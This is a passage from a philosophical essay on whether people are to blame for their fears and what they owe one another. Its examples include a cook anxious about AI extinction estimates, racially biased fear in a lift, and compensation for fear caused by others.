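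Adams holds people directly responsible only for states of mind that are about something, and only if they have enough information to appreciate its moral importance, which young children often lack. He leaves open whether someone can be to blame for a generalized anxiety. Among people who feel uneasy, those in an anxious mood have the strongest claim to be blameless, because on Kurth's account such a mood makes a person quicker to see threats everywhere.

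People can also be responsible for a feeling that is not wrong. Adams describes someone who wakes up on a workday wanting to go to the beach, a desire that is inconvenient but not bad. The cook's fear comes mostly from wanting to go on living, which is no worse.

Adams does sometimes treat fear as a moral fault when he discusses cowardice. Following the philosopher James Wallace, he argues that a man who avoids something worth doing because he overestimates the danger is still a coward if excessive fear caused the overestimate. The fault isn't carelessness, since cowards estimate dangers as carefully as brave people do. But the man is a coward only because there was something he should have done. The cook isn't a coward, since the cook still makes lunch for 300 children every day, but a nurse who abandons her patients after reading about AI may be.

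### Racially biased fear

Suppose a woman grips her bag whenever a black man gets into the lift with her. Another woman freezes whenever she sees a dog, because one bit her when she was six. Both overestimate the danger and neither can simply stop, yet most people would criticize only the woman in the lift. The difference is that she treats men who have done nothing as threats because of their race. Adams considers it a moral failure to believe that certain people lack rights they have, or to see a group as less capable than it is. Seeing a group as more dangerous than it is seems to be the same kind of moral failure.

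People who think blame requires control can explain much of this by saying that the woman in the lift is to blame only for doing nothing about her fear once she notices it, or once she should have. Nearly everyone agrees that she should work on it. People disagree about a woman who has never noticed her fear. Adams would probably blame her, because he doesn't accept ignorance of a bad attitude as an excuse for it. His view fits the experience of the man in the lift, who feels the slight whether or not she knows about it.

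Blame is harder to judge if she sincerely rejects the stereotype but tenses up anyway. Some philosophers treat her reaction as a reflex that reveals little about her. Others answer that avoiding people out of fear shows what a person cares about, whatever she claims to believe. The first view is plausible for her quickened pulse but much less plausible for a habit of waiting for the next lift.

Biased fear is also the best evidence for Yao's criticism of D'Arms and Jacobson. Yao agrees that the harm laughing at a joke would do doesn't show that the joke isn't funny. But Yao argues that feeling an emotion accurately is a moral achievement as well as an intellectual one, because people can't learn to feel in the right ways without caring about the right things. The woman's mistake about the danger is hard to separate from her disregard for the man, while the two are easy to separate in the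 case of the dog. Yao's point therefore seems strongest for fears of other people. Even then, D'Arms and Jacobson's warning applies to individual cases, since a man holding a knife isn't harmless just because it would be wrong to fear him for his race.

### The cook and the percentage

The cook's fear doesn't insult anyone or keep her from doing her duty. If she is at fault, it must be because of how she came to believe she was in danger.

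She believed Hubinger, who leads alignment research at a company that builds the systems in question. People form most of their beliefs about medicines and bridges the same way, because they can't test or inspect them themselves. Her critics can point out that surveys suggest most AI researchers are less worried than Hubinger.

Disagreement should lower her estimate of the danger, but by less than her critics may think. Suppose she gives Hubinger's 10% only one chance in ten of being right, and assumes that otherwise there is no danger. Her estimate should then be 1% over ten years, or about 1 in 1,000 each year, which is 100 times the risk to the people who lived near the imaginary chemical plant. For her estimate to match their risk, she would have to give Hubinger's figure only one chance in a thousand of being right.

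The same arithmetic could be applied to anyone who predicts doom. If a stranger on a street corner announces that the world will certainly end within ten years, and the cook gives him one chance in a hundred of being right, she also arrives at 1%. But she should give him a far lower chance, because he has no special evidence and many people like him have been wrong. Hubinger has inside knowledge of the systems, but people who work closely together can talk one another into extreme views. The cook has good reason to take Hubinger seriously, but not to treat the matter as settled.

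If her fear would have been much the same at 1%, her reaction is flawed, but the flaw is very common and wrongs nobody. Adams considers the idea that people shouldn't reproach others for faults they share. He isn't sure it is a moral principle, but critics who respond to odds no better than she does should at least be gentle with her.

The strength of her fear is also easy to defend. If a doctor told her that a growth had a one in ten chance of killing her within ten years, few people would call a month of bad sleep excessive. If she was still sleeping badly five years later, many would worry, but mainly for her sake.

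### Checking and coping

She could still have done something wrong by not checking. *An appeal to people who are smarter than me* (2023) shows how badly checking can go. It was posted on an online forum for effective altruists, who try to work out how to do the most good. Its author, a content writer, first worried that a chatbot would take her job. She spent about a month looking for a moderate consensus among experts without finding one. By then she was using every spare moment to look up estimates from anyone who sounded credible, which she compares to getting "diagnoses from about 30 different doctors".

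Her anxiety made her gather information, as Kurth would expect, but more reading could not remove an uncertainty that the experts shared. One commenter warned her that asking that forum for reassurance was like taking doubts about God to a Bible study, because people who found AI risk unconvincing would have left the discussion. The commenter added that people who had read the arguments closely mostly disagreed about which ones were persuasive, so she didn't need to defer to anyone for being cleverer.

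A duty to check must therefore be modest. We can reasonably expect the cook to read past the headline and find out whether other researchers agree. Adams doubts that people must meet any general standard of study to be blameless, and doesn't think it a sin to leave college without having taken an ethics course. How much the cook should check also depends on what she means to do. She needs to know very little to lie awake worrying, but she should know much more before she tells a room of ten-year-olds that they may not grow up.

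People can partly control how they cope with fear. Emerick, in *Oppressive Fear*, compares managing emotions to keeping a promise to meet a friend for lunch at noon. A person can't get to the restaurant just by willing it, but she can leave home in time. Similarly, an angry man can try therapy or meditation, or avoid conversations that he knows will set him off. Emerick adds that people have no duty to do what they can't, so someone who really cannot stop thinking about work at three in the morning does nothing wrong by thinking about it.

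It is less obvious whom the cook would be letting down if she didn't try. If her bad temper frightens her children or she is too tired to notice an allergy warning at work, she owes it to other people to get help. If she alone suffers, her failure to cope is at most imprudent, and strangers have no business reproaching her for it. Emerick points out that avoiding the news may calm a person, but that people also have some obligation to know what is happening in the world. The cook could stay both calm and informed by reading about AI once a week and never at bedtime.

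Replies to the content writer suggested limiting her research to a set time each day, seeing friends who would distract her, and carrying on with her career and retirement plans, which would be the better course if the danger turned out to be small. One person who worked on a jobs board for AI safety said that working on the problem was empowering, but admitted that being closer to it might add to her stress. Campaigners also often advise people to act. The anxiety of residents near Three Mile Island who acted on their concerns is a reason for caution about this advice, though not a strong one, since the anxiety may have come before the action.

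Some people will try all of this and still be afraid. Adams thinks it unmerciful to keep reproaching a person for a state of mind that she already regrets and is struggling to change, even when she deserves some reproach. Doing so to someone who deserves none would be even crueller.

### What people do because they are afraid

Acts are much easier to judge than feelings because people choose how they act. Adams, who is willing to blame people for emotions, thinks states should punish only voluntary acts and omissions. A fear may explain an act without justifying it, and an act may be proper even if the fear behind it is unfounded.

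Campaigning is the simplest case. The cook may join a march or write to her senator whether or not her fear fits the risk, just as people may campaign against a bypass that would have done no damage. She wrongs people only if she campaigns badly, for example by repeating a figure she knows is false.

Abandoning plans mostly hurts the person who does it. The content writer found it hard to save money or look for a job she liked while she thought everyone might soon die. That is sad and may be imprudent, but it isn't wicked. Abandoning plans becomes a moral matter when other people depend on them. A father who spends his daughter's college fund on a last holiday has risked her future on his own estimate of the odds, and he should have been far surer of it first.

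Fear of this kind never excuses violence. Suppose a man who believes the 10% estimate sets fire to a researcher's house. Even if his fear is fitting, the researcher was not about to kill him, the fire would not stop the other companies, and he had lawful ways to oppose them. His sincerity may affect how much people pity him, but it doesn't make the attack self-defence.

Emerick gives several examples of people using fear as an excuse for harming others, including police officers who kill people of color and homeowners who shoot at strangers who have come to the wrong door. Emerick suspects that some of them were not afraid and wanted to assert power, but thinks the excuse does damage either way, because it leads other people to accept the violence. Emerick leaves the question of blame aside, but we can easily blame a homeowner for firing through the door at a lost teenager without settling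 whether he is to blame for his fear.

### What others owe a frightened person

People who are not to blame for their fear may still have no claim against anyone for it. If a man labels sand "dynamite" as a joke, the family beside it has a claim against him because he misled them. But suppose a laboratory, after careful work, wrongly reports poison in a well and corrects the mistake the next day. The villagers were right to be afraid that night, but nobody wronged them, and the laboratory seems to owe them only the correction and an apology.

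If AI turned out to be harmless and Hubinger had honestly presented his estimate as a guess, the cook would be in the villagers' position. She would have lost a month's sleep, and neither she nor Hubinger would be to blame. A company that had good evidence of safety and kept it to itself would be to blame, because it could have spared her the fear and chose not to.

Blameworthy fear does not cancel a claim either, though it can reduce one. Suppose the neighbour with the crates of explosives is an immigrant, and the father next door dislikes immigrants. The father sleeps badly for thirty nights, but would have slept badly for only twenty if the shed's owner had not been an immigrant. The neighbour is answerable for twenty nights, because he put the family in danger, but not for the ten that the father's prejudice added. If the shed had been empty and the father had lain awake out of prejudice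 alone, the neighbour would have owed him nothing.

| | The frightened person is not at fault | Her own fault made the fear worse |
|---|---|---|
| Someone wrongly endangered or misled her | A claim for all of the fear | A claim for the fear she would have felt anyway |
| Nobody did | No claim, but she deserves the truth and some sympathy | No claim |

Nozick's rule of paying everyone exposed to a risk would change the bottom row, because people would then owe money even for dangers they were allowed to create. In practice, nobody can count the nights so exactly, so a court would need a rougher method, like California's rule for negligent smokers.

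An anxious man hasn't done anything wrong by being anxious. The English courts' requirement of ordinary fortitude concerns what a defendant could foresee, not whether nervous people are at fault, so it doesn't protect a neighbour who knows about the man's anxiety and describes the explosives to him every evening.
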